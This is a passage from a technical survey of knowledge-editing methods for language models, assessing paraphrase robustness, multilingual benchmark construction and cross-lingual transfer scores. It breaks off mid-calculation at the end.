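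Low scores on these challenges are hard to interpret. The first challenge tells the model that the new answer is wrong, so a model that tends to agree with users will abandon any answer, including one from its original training. Testing the model with the same challenges on unedited facts would show how much of the drop is specific to edits. MEGA, a method that Cao and colleagues propose, scored 97% to 100% on both challenges. It leaves the weights unchanged and shifts activations in the middle and later layers when a question is similar enough to an edit. But it learns this shift from paraphrased prompts, so its scores of 91% to 93% on paraphrases don't measure generalization from a single wording.

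*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RILKE, a method for edits that consist of long free text. For each edit, RILKE trains a small module that changes a hidden state in a middle layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It answers a new question using the module whose stored question is most similar, or no module if the cosine similarity is below 0.9. To prepare the module for rewordings, the training adds random noise to the hidden state of the original question and penalizes the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the noise. This should help if a paraphrase produces a hidden state near the original one, because the module learns to give the same answer throughout that neighborhood.

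In an ablation, the researchers removed this noise objective from RILKE. They scored answers by the cosine similarity between their sentence embeddings and those of reference texts. On paraphrased questions, the objective raised the average score from 0.959 to 0.984 after 100 edits, and from 0.909 to 0.963 after 1,000. The second increase closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Even without the objective, RILKE scored well above the other methods. The best of these on paraphrases, WISE, reached 0.673 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

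A long answer can score highly on sentence similarity even if one detail is wrong. On zsRE, which has short answers, RILKE scored 99% on the edit prompts but only 71% on the paraphrases after 3,000 edits to the same Llama model. That was still the highest paraphrase score in the comparison, with WISE second at 60%.

### Several edits to one subject

Rewordings cause more trouble when one subject has several edits. Suppose someone changes Feynman's wife, employer and birthplace. ROME and MEMIT compute nearly the same key for all three facts but a different value for each, and a matrix can't return three values for one key. MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, avoids the conflict by searching for a single value that makes all the new answers likely.

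In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues found that such edits often fail when the prompt changes from a statement to a question with instructions. They made the edits with statements from S2RKE, a dataset with several facts per subject, and tested them with 2,000 generated questions in an instruction format. They compared existing methods with their own, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing). These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent:

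| Method | Question made from the edit prompt | Question made from a paraphrase | Gain on paraphrases over the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.0 | 38.7 | |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 14.1 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 25.1 |

On paraphrases, RoSE scored 63.8% and MEMIT-Merge 52.8%. RoSE's gain over the unedited baseline was nearly twice as large as MEMIT-Merge's. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoSE reached 66.9% and MEMIT-Merge 58.5%, from a baseline of 41.2%.

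When Liu and colleagues used the original statements, MEMIT-Merge scored 99.2% on the edit prompts but 55.6% on the paraphrases, so it already had trouble with ordinary rewordings. Switching to questions and instructions lowered the edit-prompt score by 23.7 points and the paraphrase score by only 2.8.

RoSE makes two changes to MEMIT-Merge. It replaces the covariance matrix C in the update with the identity matrix, and it searches for the shared value using eight templates per relation in different linguistic forms. Removing either change lowered both scores. RoSE's search covers several kinds of wording and MEMIT-Merge's covers one, so RoSE's advantage comes at least partly from the additional wordings.

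A more realistic test used facts from long conversations, edited in batches of 5 to 10. The unedited Qwen model had an average token F1 of 11.3 out of 100, while MEMIT-Merge reached 15.9 and RoSE reached 21.9. Some questions required several steps or reasoning about time, but even on simple questions RoSE scored only 22.3.

### Why a rewording retrieves only part of an edit

ROME computes its key for Feynman, k, only from short texts that end in his name. A reworded question or another name produces a somewhat different key, k′, so the layer adds only the fraction kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) of the edit residual.

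In the two-dimensional example with the key k = (2, 1), suppose that one rewording halves the second coordinate and another halves the first. The table gives the share of the residual that each retrieves, both with the C of that example, whose rows are (4, 0) and (0, 1), and with the identity matrix in its place:

| Key of the question | Share with C | Share with the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
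| (2, 1), the edit prompt | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.6 |

For the key (2, 0.5), the edited layer returns (0.5, 2) instead of the stored value (0, 3). Whether the model still answers "Gweneth Howarth" depends on how close the value must be to (0, 3) for the later layers to produce that name. An edit can therefore succeed on a rewording that retrieves only part of the change, or fail on one that retrieves most of it.

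The covariance matrix C makes the edit work less well on the first rewording and better on the second. Existing keys vary little along the second axis, so C⁻¹ gives that axis more weight and makes the edit more sensitive to changes along it. Removing C should help only if rewordings mostly change keys in directions where keys from ordinary text vary little.

### The covariance account

Liu and colleagues argue that C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between the keys for different wordings of a fact, and call this the covariance trap. In Qwen, keys for the statement, question and instruction forms of the same fact had cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92, so the input to the edited matrix changes little with the wording.

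They test this by comparing two lengths. The activation deviation, D, is the length of the difference between what the edit adds for the original key and what it adds for the reworded one. The tolerance radius, R, is the largest amount of random noise that the stored value can take while the new answer keeps a probability of at least 0.9. An edit should survive a rewording if D is no larger than R. The averages were as follows:

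| Quantity | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| R, one edit per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| R, several edits per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| D with the covariance matrix | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| D with the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |

R shrinks when a subject has several edits because one value has to produce several answers. The gradients for the different relations are almost perpendicular, so all the edits succeed in only a small part of the search space. In Qwen, removing C then brings D below R, as this explanation predicts.

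In Llama, D falls only from 2.6 to 2.2, which is still above 1.7, and RoSE also needs its varied templates to widen the tolerance. The covariance matrix can therefore be only part of the cause in Llama.

The account also explains little about the ordinary case of one edit per subject, where R is so large that rewordings should rarely matter. Yet the single ROME edits that Cao and colleagues tested, although in other models, lost about a fifth of their accuracy on paraphrases. Liu and colleagues suggest that single edits work well on paraphrases because they overfit, so the edited model tends to produce the new object whenever the subject appears. If so, a high paraphrase score can be a sign of overfitting. Testers can check by asking where Feynman was born and seeing whether the model answers "Gweneth Howarth". On such questions about a subject's other relations, Cao and colleagues measured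 scores for ROME of 27% on GPT2-XL and 53% on LLaMA2-7B. They give no score for the unedited models, so some of the errors may predate the edits.

The mathematical argument for the trap has a gap. For a single edit, the deviation D is the length of ΔWδ, where δ = k′ − k is the change in the key. The derivation assumes that kᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero and on that basis replaces D with the length of C⁻¹δ, which can be large. But ΔW multiplies the residual r by that same product, kᵀC⁻¹δ, so if the product were zero, the edit would add the same amount for both keys and D would be zero. The derivation therefore doesn't explain the measured difference between 26.1 and 17.4, although the measurement still stands.

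Comparing D with R is also indirect, because R comes from noise in random directions, whereas a rewording that retrieves less of a single edit shortens the change along r, the direction that produces the new answer. A value might withstand a large random disturbance but fail after a smaller loss along r. A more direct test of the account would be to record D and the model's answer for each rewording, then check whether the edits with the largest deviations are the ones that fail.

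### When the new wording needs a different value

Even a perfect match between keys wouldn't guarantee the right answer, because the search for the value also used only one prompt. Later layers combine this value with the rest of the question, so a reworded question may need a different value.

Verma and colleagues studied 21 facts that have a reversed form, such as "The capital of X is Y" and "Y is the capital of X". For each fact, they compared the residual r from the original prompt with the residual needed to edit another wording. They split the second residual into a part along r and a part perpendicular to it. A ROME edit can add only multiples of r, so it can't supply the perpendicular part.

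The perpendicular part was on average 0.718 times as long as r for an English paraphrase, 0.829 times for the reversed English formulation, and 0.826 times for a German translation. Reversing a sentence in English increased the mismatch about as much as translating it into German, and most of the mismatch was already present with a simple paraphrase.

Verma and colleagues measured only the vectors in this experiment and did not check whether the edited model answered the reworded prompts correctly. The wide tolerance of single edits in Qwen suggests that many different values can produce the same answer, so a large perpendicular part doesn't necessarily mean the edit fails. Gradient descent may also find different values for the same prompt if the random openings change. Repeating the search on an unchanged prompt would show how much of the 0.718 comes from the search itself rather than the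 new wording.

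## Choosing or building a multilingual test set

Testing many facts in many languages requires thousands of translated questions, so most multilingual test sets are machine translations of English ones. A badly translated question or answer can make an edit appear to have failed in another language when it actually carried over.

### Eight sets compared

Wang and colleagues built Bi-ZsRE from a Chinese translation of zsRE. MzsRE added ten more languages, and BMIKE-53 combined several datasets and covers 53 languages. *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) translated edits from MQuAKE to make CroLin-MQuAKE. *CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) translated CounterFact into four languages to create Multi-CounterFact. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting from Chinese facts.

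| Set | Languages | Size | Source and translation | Human check | Questions for each edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-ZsRE | 2 | | zsRE, translated by GPT-4 | | Edit prompt, paraphrase, one unrelated question |
| MzsRE | 12 | 742 test edits | Bi-ZsRE, machine translation | | As in Bi-ZsRE |
| BMIKE-53 | 53 | | Several datasets, machine translation | | Includes one unrelated question |
| MLaKE | 5 | | Chains of facts, with questions by ChatGPT | | Multi-step questions |
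| CroLin-MQuAKE | 8 | 3,000 false and 1,868 real updates per language | MQuAKE, Google Translate | 50 edits in each of four languages | Multi-step questions in English |
| BabelEdits | 60 | 13,366 facts | BabelNet, Google Translate with markers | Up to 100 prompts in each of six languages | Edit prompt, paraphrase, other names, one unrelated question, multi-step question |
| CLM-Bench | 2 | 1,010 pairs | DeepSeek-R1, Chinese first | Manual review of the set | Edit prompt, paraphrase, unrelated question |
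| Multi-CounterFact | 5 | 20,000 records | CounterFact, translated by GPT-4o-mini | 250 records in Chinese and Japanese | Edit prompt, two paraphrases, ten unrelated questions |

Green and colleagues describe the first four sets only briefly, which leaves some cells empty.

Bi-ZsRE and MzsRE are useful for comparing a new method with earlier results. MzsRE is based on Bi-ZsRE, so a flawed zsRE question can appear in both, and similar scores on the two are weaker evidence than similar scores on unrelated sets. BMIKE-53 and BabelEdits are better for measuring how many languages an edit carries over to, and BabelEdits also tests other names for the subject. Multi-CounterFact tests side effects most closely. CLM-Bench is the natural choice for facts that matter to Chinese speakers.

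For multi-step questions, the choice of test set depends on whether the edits or the questions need to be in other languages. In CroLin-MQuAKE, only the edits are in other languages, so it can test whether a German edit affects an English question about the occupation of Feynman's wife, but not whether an English edit affects the German question. Khandelwal and colleagues also translated only one edit per example, although 1,907 of the 3,000 examples with false updates contain two or more. The other edits apparently stay in English, so a German score may reflect both German and English edits.

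Green and colleagues describe MLaKE's chains of facts as parallel across its five languages, but Khandelwal and colleagues write that it lacks parallel examples. If each language has its own facts, a low score in one language may only mean that its questions are harder. Users should check the data to see which description is right before comparing languages.

Licences may also limit the choice. BabelEdits contains data from BabelNet, which has a non-commercial licence, and Green and colleagues found no licence for MzsRE.

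### Building BabelEdits step by step

Green and colleagues began with the 50 languages of XTREME-R, an established multilingual benchmark. They removed Wolof, which Google Translate did not support, and added 11 supported languages whose Wikipedias have more than 500,000 articles. Nine of the resulting 60 are in the second-lowest of six classes on a common scale of language resources, including Norwegian, even though its Wikipedia has about 1.5 million articles. The paper also lists Arabic as the script of Yoruba and a Brahmic script for Tagalog, but both languages normally use the Latin alphabet. Anyone who groups results by script or resources should check these labels first.

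To find subjects, the researchers took the 30,000 most viewed pages of 2021 from each Wikipedia and looked up the titles in BabelNet, a large knowledge graph that merges Wikipedia, Wikidata, the dictionary WordNet and other sources. BabelNet groups all the names of one entity or concept, in every language, into a synset. The researchers kept a page only if its synset had a name in all 60 languages, then sampled 20,000 pages from each Wikipedia. They avoided more recent years because older models might not know the subjects.

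The 60-language rule lets researchers test every fact in every language, but it excludes people and places known in only a few languages. Popular topics also dominate the page views. In the test part, 26% of the subjects belong to media and press, 16% to sport, games and recreation, and only 0.1% to food and drink.

Green and colleagues next picked 132 of the 200 most frequent relations by hand. They dropped relations with many possible answers and those that make no sense to edit, such as the given name of Miklós Horthy. They also dropped narrow technical relations and ones that only describe how Wikipedia or BabelNet is organized. GPT-4o then wrote a question template and one rephrasing for each relation. All facts with the same relation share these two wordings, so an error in a template affects all of them. The paper's example template, "Where is ⟨s⟩ located in?", has a superfluous "in".

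To create an edit, the procedure picks one of the subject's relations at random, looks up the true object, and takes a new object from another fact with the same relation. The new object is usually in the same category as the true one, so Feynman's new wife is a person and not a city. But the edit may not contradict the original fact. For example, if the Eiffel Tower's location is changed from Paris to Europe, both statements are true. Another fact, with a different relation, provides the locality question. For the multi-step question, the procedure follows the graph from the new object to a further fact if one exists, such as from Gweneth Howarth to her occupation.

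A name translated alone has no context, but after a whole sentence is translated, a program can't identify which words are the name. Green and colleagues therefore put one pair of markers around the subject and another around the new answer, and sent the marked question and answer to Google Translate together. In one example, a question about the language Leonardo DiCaprio speaks, the markers enclose his name and the answer "Japanese". The markers reappear in the translation, so a program can find the subject and replace it with its names from BabelNet. A different name may require a different article, gender or case, so the last step passes the new sentence through NLLB, a translation model, to repair the grammar.

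BabelNet fills some gaps in less-resourced languages by machine translation. Green and colleagues excluded those names, along with Wikipedia redirects, and kept names from Wikipedia, OmegaWiki and two wordnets. The number of names that remain varies greatly by language. These are the entities with more than one name, out of the 1,042 in the test part:

| Language | Entities with more than one name |
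|---|---|
| Persian | 819 |
| Japanese | 775 |
| Chinese | 677 |
| English | 205 |
| French | 79 |
| Italian | 58 |
| Yoruba | 18 |
| Norwegian | 14 |

Across all 60 languages, 79% of the entries have only one name. The counts probably refer to the subjects. If so, a score for other names in Italian is based on at most 58 subjects. Differences between languages on this measure may therefore be due to different subjects, and a Norwegian score would mean very little.

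The paper gives a total of 13,366 facts, but its training (11,498), validation (480) and test (1,042) sets add up to only 13,020. The counts of names add up to 1,042 in each language, which supports the figure for the test set. The paper doesn't explain the missing 346 facts, so users should count the records in the version they download and report that number. No relation appears in more than one set, so an editing method that needs training, such as MEND, won't have been trained on the relations it is tested on.

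### What native speakers thought of the translations

Green and colleagues compared their translations with those from the usual procedure, which translates the subject, object and question separately. They looked only at test prompts where the two translations differed, and native speakers chose the better one without knowing which method had produced it.

| Language | Prompts that differed, out of 1,042 | Pairs judged | Share preferring the marker version |
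|---|---|---|---|
| French | 429 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Italian | 512 | 100 | 89.0% |
| German | 193 | 83 | 81.9% |
| Spanish | 339 | 100 | 76.0% |
| Croatian | 133 | 71 | 59.2% |
| Russian | 331 | 100 | 56.0% |

The markers clearly helped in French, Italian, German and Spanish. The Russian result is compatible with no preference (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 66%), and so is the Croatian result. In both languages, the ending of a name changes with its role in the sentence, which may make marked names harder to translate correctly.

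The annotators had to choose one version even if both were wrong, so the study shows which method is better but not what share of BabelEdits questions contain an error. Four of the six annotators co-wrote the paper, although hiding the origin of each version reduces the risk of bias. The study covered six languages, all European, and used only the original prompts, not those with a substituted name. Test questions in languages such as Burmese or Quechua, or with substituted names, need a separate check.

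### How translation errors change the scores

Green and colleagues give four examples of how Google Translate handles names in isolation. The country Turkey became "Truthahn", the bird, in German. The title "Mortal Kombat" became "Combattimento Mortale" in Italian, where the English name is correct. The drink Mountain Dew became whisky in French, perhaps because "mountain dew" is an old expression for illegally distilled spirits. The year 2006 became 2549 in Thai.

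The Thai example is less clear-cut than the others. Thailand uses the Buddhist calendar, which is 543 years ahead of the Gregorian one, so 2549 is the same year as 2006. Green and colleagues count 2549 as an error, but many Thai readers would consider it correct. The main problem is that the test accepts only one of the two numbers.

Errors in the expected answers lower scores for English edits more than for native edits. Suppose an edit changes the answer to a question to Turkey, the country, but the German record mistranslates it as "Truthahn", the bird. After an English edit, the model may correctly answer "Türkei" in German, which the test marks wrong. A native edit made from the same record trains the model to answer "Truthahn", which the test marks correct. If both kinds of edit really work in 80% of cases and one expected answer in ten has this fault, the native edit scores 80% and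 the English edit only 72%, a gap that looks like failed transfer but comes entirely from the faulty answers.

A correct translation can cause the same problem if the entity has several names and the test accepts only one. BabelEdits reduces this by accepting any of the object's listed names, but most entries list just one.

Templates create a different kind of error. In Croatian, "Who is Richard Feynman's wife?" is "Tko je supruga Richarda Feynmana?", where the "-a" endings on the name mark possession. Inserting the dictionary form of the name produces the ungrammatical "Tko je supruga Richard Feynman?" In Italian, inserting "Stati Uniti" into a template for "the capital of" gives "la capitale di Stati Uniti" instead of "la capitale degli Stati Uniti".

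Such mistakes could move scores in either direction. A model may handle the ungrammatical Croatian question worse because such text was rare in its training data. But "Feynman" without the ending is closer to the English form, and ROME takes its key from the last token of the name, so the faulty question may trigger the edit more strongly than the correct one. Testers can measure the effect by asking the model both versions before and after the edit.

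Even a perfectly translated question can be about something that speakers of the test language rarely discuss. Hu and colleagues criticize translated sets for including many foreign people and places that are obscure in Chinese and omitting entities that matter to Chinese speakers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own set and add that it makes translation errors more likely. If a model doesn't connect the Chinese form of a name with the English one, an edit made in English is unlikely to change its answer to the Chinese question. A separate score for facts that the model could already state correctly in both languages before the edit would help distinguish this problem from a general failure of transfer.

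### Why back-translation is a weak check

Some researchers check translations by translating them back into English and comparing the result with the original, usually with BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. Khandelwal and colleagues used 50 samples per language and obtained 71.7 for Spanish, 65.9 for Swahili, 40.0 for Russian and 23.0 for Chinese. But an expert who checked Chinese translations found that all of them preserved the meaning. Jiang and colleagues obtained 57.0 for Chinese, using a different translator and 200 samples from different data.

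The low Chinese score was apparently a false alarm, since a back-translation can use different words for the same meaning. The more serious weakness is that back-translation hides some errors. If the country Turkey is mistranslated into German as "Truthahn", the bird, it comes back as "turkey", and only the missing capital letter shows the mistake. Back-translation may help to find garbled sentences, but a reader still has to check that the name refers to the right thing.

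For Multi-CounterFact, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate each record as a whole, so that the names had some context without markers. Two of the researchers then read 250 sampled records in Chinese and Japanese, the languages with the lowest BLEU scores, and found that 1% needed correction. They did not report a similar check for German or French.

### Starting from Chinese

CLM-Bench avoids limiting its facts to those found in an English source. Hu and colleagues defined 24 subject areas and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate Chinese entries in each, together with English versions. Each entry contains a subject, a prompt, a rephrased prompt, the true answer and a false new answer. They removed duplicates by hand from about 1,100 entries, and reviewers checked that the true answers were accurate, the new answers were wrong, and the English was fluent. This left 1,010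 entries. Chinese literature makes up 10.1% of them and modern Chinese history only 0.8%, or about eight entries, so some areas have too few entries to support separate conclusions.

Facts generated by a language model come without a source, whereas anyone can look up the BabelNet link behind each BabelEdits fact. DeepSeek-R1 can write false answers as fluently as true ones, so accuracy depends on the reviewers. It also tends to generate facts that appeared often in its training data, which other language models have probably learned too. These facts are convenient for editing experiments, but the set may leave out the less familiar knowledge for which a Chinese-first test would be most valuable. The model also generates the rephrased prompts, which may vary less than questions from different people.

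The method still requires translation, but from Chinese into English, so the English version of a question about Chinese literature may contain a name that is obscure in English. Hu and colleagues try to limit this by choosing entities that are significant in both languages, but this also excludes some of the most distinctively Chinese material. Their locality questions still come from English data (zsRE and CounterFact), so an edit about a Chinese novel could cause errors about other Chinese novels without affecting the locality score.

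Khandelwal and colleagues argue that parallel sets like theirs allow a direct comparison between languages because the facts are identical, but they concede that most of their edits concern the English-speaking world. A test set could keep this comparison and broaden its coverage by having one part with facts known in both languages and another with facts that matter mainly in the test language. Averaging the two parts' scores would hide the difference that the second part is meant to reveal.

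### One unrelated question or ten

Bi-ZsRE, MzsRE and BMIKE-53 have only one unrelated question per edit. If that question is as distant from the edited fact as the one about the Eiffel Tower, it can't show that the model now names Gweneth Howarth as the wife of every physicist. Jiang and colleagues raise the same objection to BabelEdits, because its unrelated questions often differ from the edited fact in both subject and relation.

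For each edit, Multi-CounterFact includes ten questions about other subjects with the same relation as the edited fact. For an edit to the name of Feynman's wife, these would be questions about the wives of ten other people. If an edit changes one in five such answers, a single question has a 20% chance of revealing the damage. Ten questions have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of revealing it at least once, provided the answers change independently.

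Over thousands of edits, one question per edit could still give a good estimate of the average damage, if the question were similar enough to the edited fact. Asking ten questions per edit mainly helps show which edits do harm and how far the harm spreads. It doesn't provide ten times as much evidence about a method, because answers to questions about the same edit tend to change together. Jiang and colleagues used 200 edits and 2,000 unrelated questions per target language in their main tests, so the uncertainty of the average depends largely on the number of edits.

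The choice of questions seems to affect locality scores. With GPT-4o-mini and English edits tested in German, French and Chinese, the retrieval method ReMaKE averaged 46.8% locality on MzsRE and 21.6% on Multi-CounterFact. The two sets also contain different facts, so the number and similarity of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

Ten questions about the same relation still cover only one kind of side effect. To detect an overfitted edit, a test also needs questions about the subject's other relations, such as Feynman's birthplace.

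Each question also needs a single correct answer. One Multi-CounterFact edit changes the official language of the United Nations to Indonesian, and an unrelated question asks for the official language of South Africa. The United Nations has six official languages and South Africa has more than ten. After the edit, a model could switch from one correct answer about South Africa to another, and the test would count the switch as damage.

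When many edits are active at once, a question chosen as unrelated to one edit may be about a fact that another edit has changed, in which case its answer should change. Jiang and colleagues removed such questions, along with duplicate or conflicting edits, which reduced a sample of 1,500 records to 946. They also deleted the irrelevant text that precedes many CounterFact paraphrases, such as a sentence about an unreleased album before a statement about the actress Danielle Darrieux. This makes the paraphrases easier to translate, but scores on them are no longer comparable with those on the original English set, where the extra text is part of the difficulty.

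### A procedure for a new language

The following steps avoid most of these problems. They assume English edits and one new test language.

1. Choose subjects from the most viewed Wikipedia pages in both languages. Label those that are well known in only one of them, and report their scores separately.
2. Choose relations with one clear answer. Have a native speaker write the question and several rewordings for each relation, and store names in every grammatical form that the questions need.
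3. Take names from Wikipedia or a knowledge graph instead of translating them. List every acceptable answer, including other spellings, scripts and calendars.
4. Draw each new answer from the same category as the old one. Check that it contradicts the old answer and that no two edits conflict.
5. Write about ten unrelated questions per edit. Include some with the same relation and others with the same subject, and remove any that concern another edited fact.
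6. Have native speakers who did not build the set read a random sample, and publish the number and types of errors. If they find none in 300 records, the true error rate is probably below 1%.
7. Ask the unedited model every question in both languages. Then make the same edits in the test language to obtain the native scores, using answers that someone has already checked.

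## Testing whether an edit reaches other languages

To find out whether the English edit about Feynman's wife reaches Italian, a tester needs three versions of the same model: one without the edit, one with the edit made in English, and one with the edit made in Italian. Each version answers the same questions in both languages, which gives six scores:

| Version of the model | English questions | Italian questions |
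|---|---|---|
| Unedited | a | b |
| Edited in English | c | d |
| Edited in Italian | e | f |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the unedited model all the questions in both languages, to get a and b.
2. Make the edit in English and ask again, to get c and d. If c is hardly higher than a, stop, because the edit has failed in its own language and there is nothing to transfer.
3. Go back to the unedited model, make the same edit in Italian, and ask a third time, to get e and f.
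4. Calculate what share of the native gain each edit achieves in the other language:

> English to Italian: (d − b) / (f − b)
>
> Italian to English: (e − a) / (c − a)

A tester who has edited the same fact separately in two languages can measure transfer in both directions without further edits, because the edit made in each language serves as the baseline for transfer into that language. The tester should also ask reworded versions of the question, and unrelated questions, in both languages.

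Most published studies report the four scores after editing and leave out a and b. The results below come from methods that change the model's weights and weren't designed for multiple languages.

### Early results

Wang and colleagues credit Yang Xu and others with introducing the task in 2023, along with a "language anisotropic" editing method for mBERT, an older multilingual model used to classify text.

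Beniwal, D and Singh (2024), in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, tested existing methods on six languages. They used MEND, KnowledgeEditor and fine-tuning to edit mBERT, the similar XLM-RoBERTa, and BLOOM-560M, a small model that generates text. The task was fact-checking: the model reads a claim and answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Each of 1,193 edits flips the answer to one claim, and succeeds if the model also gives the flipped answer to a reworded version. These are the results in percent for MEND edits to the last four layers of mBERT, after training on English fact-checking data:

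| Edit language | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 59.9 | 64.0 |
| Spanish | 75.9 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Hindi | 59.3 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Gujarati | 53.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 85.5 | 99.2 | 90.1 |

Edits carried over well within the European group and within the Indian group, but much less well between the two. When the researchers edited the first four layers instead, edits made in Gujarati and tested in English scored 52.6%, as did edits in the other direction.

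With two possible answers, those scores are no better than guessing. Random answers to 1,193 claims would score between 47.2% and 52.8% in 95% of tests. Scores can fall below 50% because a model that keeps its old answer is marked wrong. After Gujarati edits to four randomly chosen layers, BLOOM gave the flipped answer for only 32.9% of Gujarati claims.

The unedited score could also be well below 50%. If the edits reverse correct labels and a model classifies 75% of the claims correctly, it gives the flipped answer for only 25% of them before any edit. A score of 52% would then mean that the edits changed many answers, though perhaps only by making them more random. The main results don't include an unedited score, so we can't tell from them whether 52% means no transfer.

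Some of the success within the Indian group may also have little to do with the edited claims. The Hindi edits in the table changed about 20% of answers to unrelated claims in Hindi and 13% in Bengali, but fewer than 1% in English. An edit that pushes the model towards one label in Bengali will sometimes produce the right answer by accident. This can't account for all of the 91.5%, but it makes that figure hard to compare with the English ones.

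Wang and colleagues used models that generate their answers, so guessing is less of a problem, but token F1 gives partial credit to answers that aren't exactly right. After English fine-tuning, Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B had an average F1 of 22.1 on reworded Chinese questions, although only 0.1% of its answers were exactly right. ROME's F1 of 26.7 on the same questions therefore overstates transfer. By exact match, the English ROME edits scored 87.9% on reworded English questions and 6.8% on Chinese ones.

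These edits changed answers to unrelated Chinese questions more often than they corrected Chinese answers about the edited facts. They altered the model's exact answer to 32% of unrelated Chinese questions, compared with 19% of unrelated English ones. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B the difference disappeared, with 15% altered in Chinese and 18% in English.

### English edits tested in four other languages

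Verma and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B with facts from CounterFact and zsRE and tested it in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They report the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. They also report the average change in the model's preference, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's. This second measure accounts for the unedited baseline because it compares the model before and after the edit.

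The results for AlphaEdit on CounterFact, with edits in batches of 50, were as follows. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of the native gain:

| Test language | New answer more probable after English edit (%) | Change in preference, English edit | Change in preference, native edit | Share of native gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.99 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 1 |
| German | 89.61 | 4.63 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
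| Hindi | 58.74 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Urdu | 54.08 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Chinese | 57.86 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 0.14 |

The percentages understate the drop from German to Hindi. The average change of 4.63 in German multiplies the ratio between the two answers by about 100, whereas the average change of 0.29 in Hindi multiplies it by only 1.33. Suppose an unedited model assigns "Mary Louise Bell" 20 times the probability of "Gweneth Howarth". The German change would make Howarth about five times as probable as Bell, but after the Hindi change Bell would still be 15 times as probable as Howarth.

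The unedited model probably already preferred the new answer in many of the Hindi cases, which would explain how 58.74% of the edits succeed with so small a change. Verma and colleagues don't report the unedited percentage, but they also tried AlphaEdit on layers 20–24, where English edits had almost no average effect on Hindi (0.02) or Chinese (0.005). The success rates were still 48.54% for Hindi and 51.17% for Chinese. If these are close to the unedited rates, editing raised the main Hindi result by only about 10 points and the Chinese result by about 7.

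This estimate is rough because gains and losses on individual facts can cancel out in an average. At layers 24–28, with an average change of 0.02, the Chinese score was 64.76%, higher than the main result.

The German share of 2.23 means that the English edit worked better in German than an edit made in German, because AlphaEdit's German edits were weak on CounterFact. On zsRE, the German share is 0.67.

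### When German scores higher than English

After English edits on CounterFact, ROME scored 72.62% in German but only 50.78% in English. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that the edits worked better in German than in the language they were made in.

ROME's English edits, however, barely worked in this experiment. They changed the preference in English by only 0.24, while German edits changed it by 0.88 in English and by 1.30 in German. When edits were tested in the language they were made in, English had the weakest result of the five languages, even though Verma and colleagues had chosen the layer for its English results. In choosing it, they considered only how much more probable the new answer became. An edit that also makes the old answer more probable could meet that criterion and still do badly when the two answers are compared.

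German probably also started from a higher baseline. On zsRE, the English ROME edits changed the preference by an average of 0.94 in English and 0.37 in German, yet the German score was again higher, 82.77% against 76.12%. This could happen if the model already preferred the new answer, or nearly did, in more of the German cases. A few English facts with very large changes could produce the same pattern, so confirming the higher baseline would require the unedited model's scores.

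MEMIT failed on CounterFact, scoring 5.15% in English and 13.02% in German. On average, its English edits made the model prefer the old answer more strongly than before, so its results can't show whether edits transfer to other languages.

In the other model, Gemma-3-4B, transfer did not consistently decline with distance between languages. With ROME on CounterFact, English edits achieved a larger share of the native gain in Hindi (32%) than in German (23%), and much smaller shares in Urdu (11%) and Chinese (3%). With AlphaEdit, English edits changed the preference by 8.64 in Hindi and 9.85 in Urdu, more than native edits did (5.69 and 1.91). Urdu edits changed it by 12.79 in English, over six times their effect in Urdu.

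This could be strong transfer or damage to the model. A model that has lost the old answer no longer prefers it, so its score rises even if it hasn't learned the new answer. Scores for unrelated questions in each language, or freely generated answers, would help distinguish transfer from damage.

### The missing baseline in CLM-Bench

Hu and colleagues tested whether edits carry over between Chinese and English using CLM-Bench, a dataset they built. They made 1,000 edits at once in one language, then measured the share of answer tokens the model got right in each language. With MEMIT on Llama3-8B, the model got 63.21% right in Chinese and 19.55% in English after Chinese edits. After English edits, it got 75.47% right in English and 44.42% in Chinese.

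Without a baseline, English edits seem to reach Chinese fairly well, since 44.42 is 70% of the native Chinese score. Chinese edits seem to do much worse in English, with 26% of the native score. Hu and colleagues report no unedited scores, but their results for PMET, another locate-then-edit method, offer a substitute:

| Edits to Llama3-8B | Chinese prompts (%) | English prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
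| MEMIT, in Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 |
| MEMIT, in English | 44.42 | 75.47 |
| PMET, in Chinese | 41.83 | 19.50 |
| PMET, in English | 43.15 | 19.60 |

PMET apparently installed almost none of the new facts. Its English score is nearly the same whether the edits were in English or Chinese, and its Chinese score is slightly lower after Chinese edits. An unedited Llama3-8B would therefore probably score about 43% in Chinese and 19.5% in English. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives:

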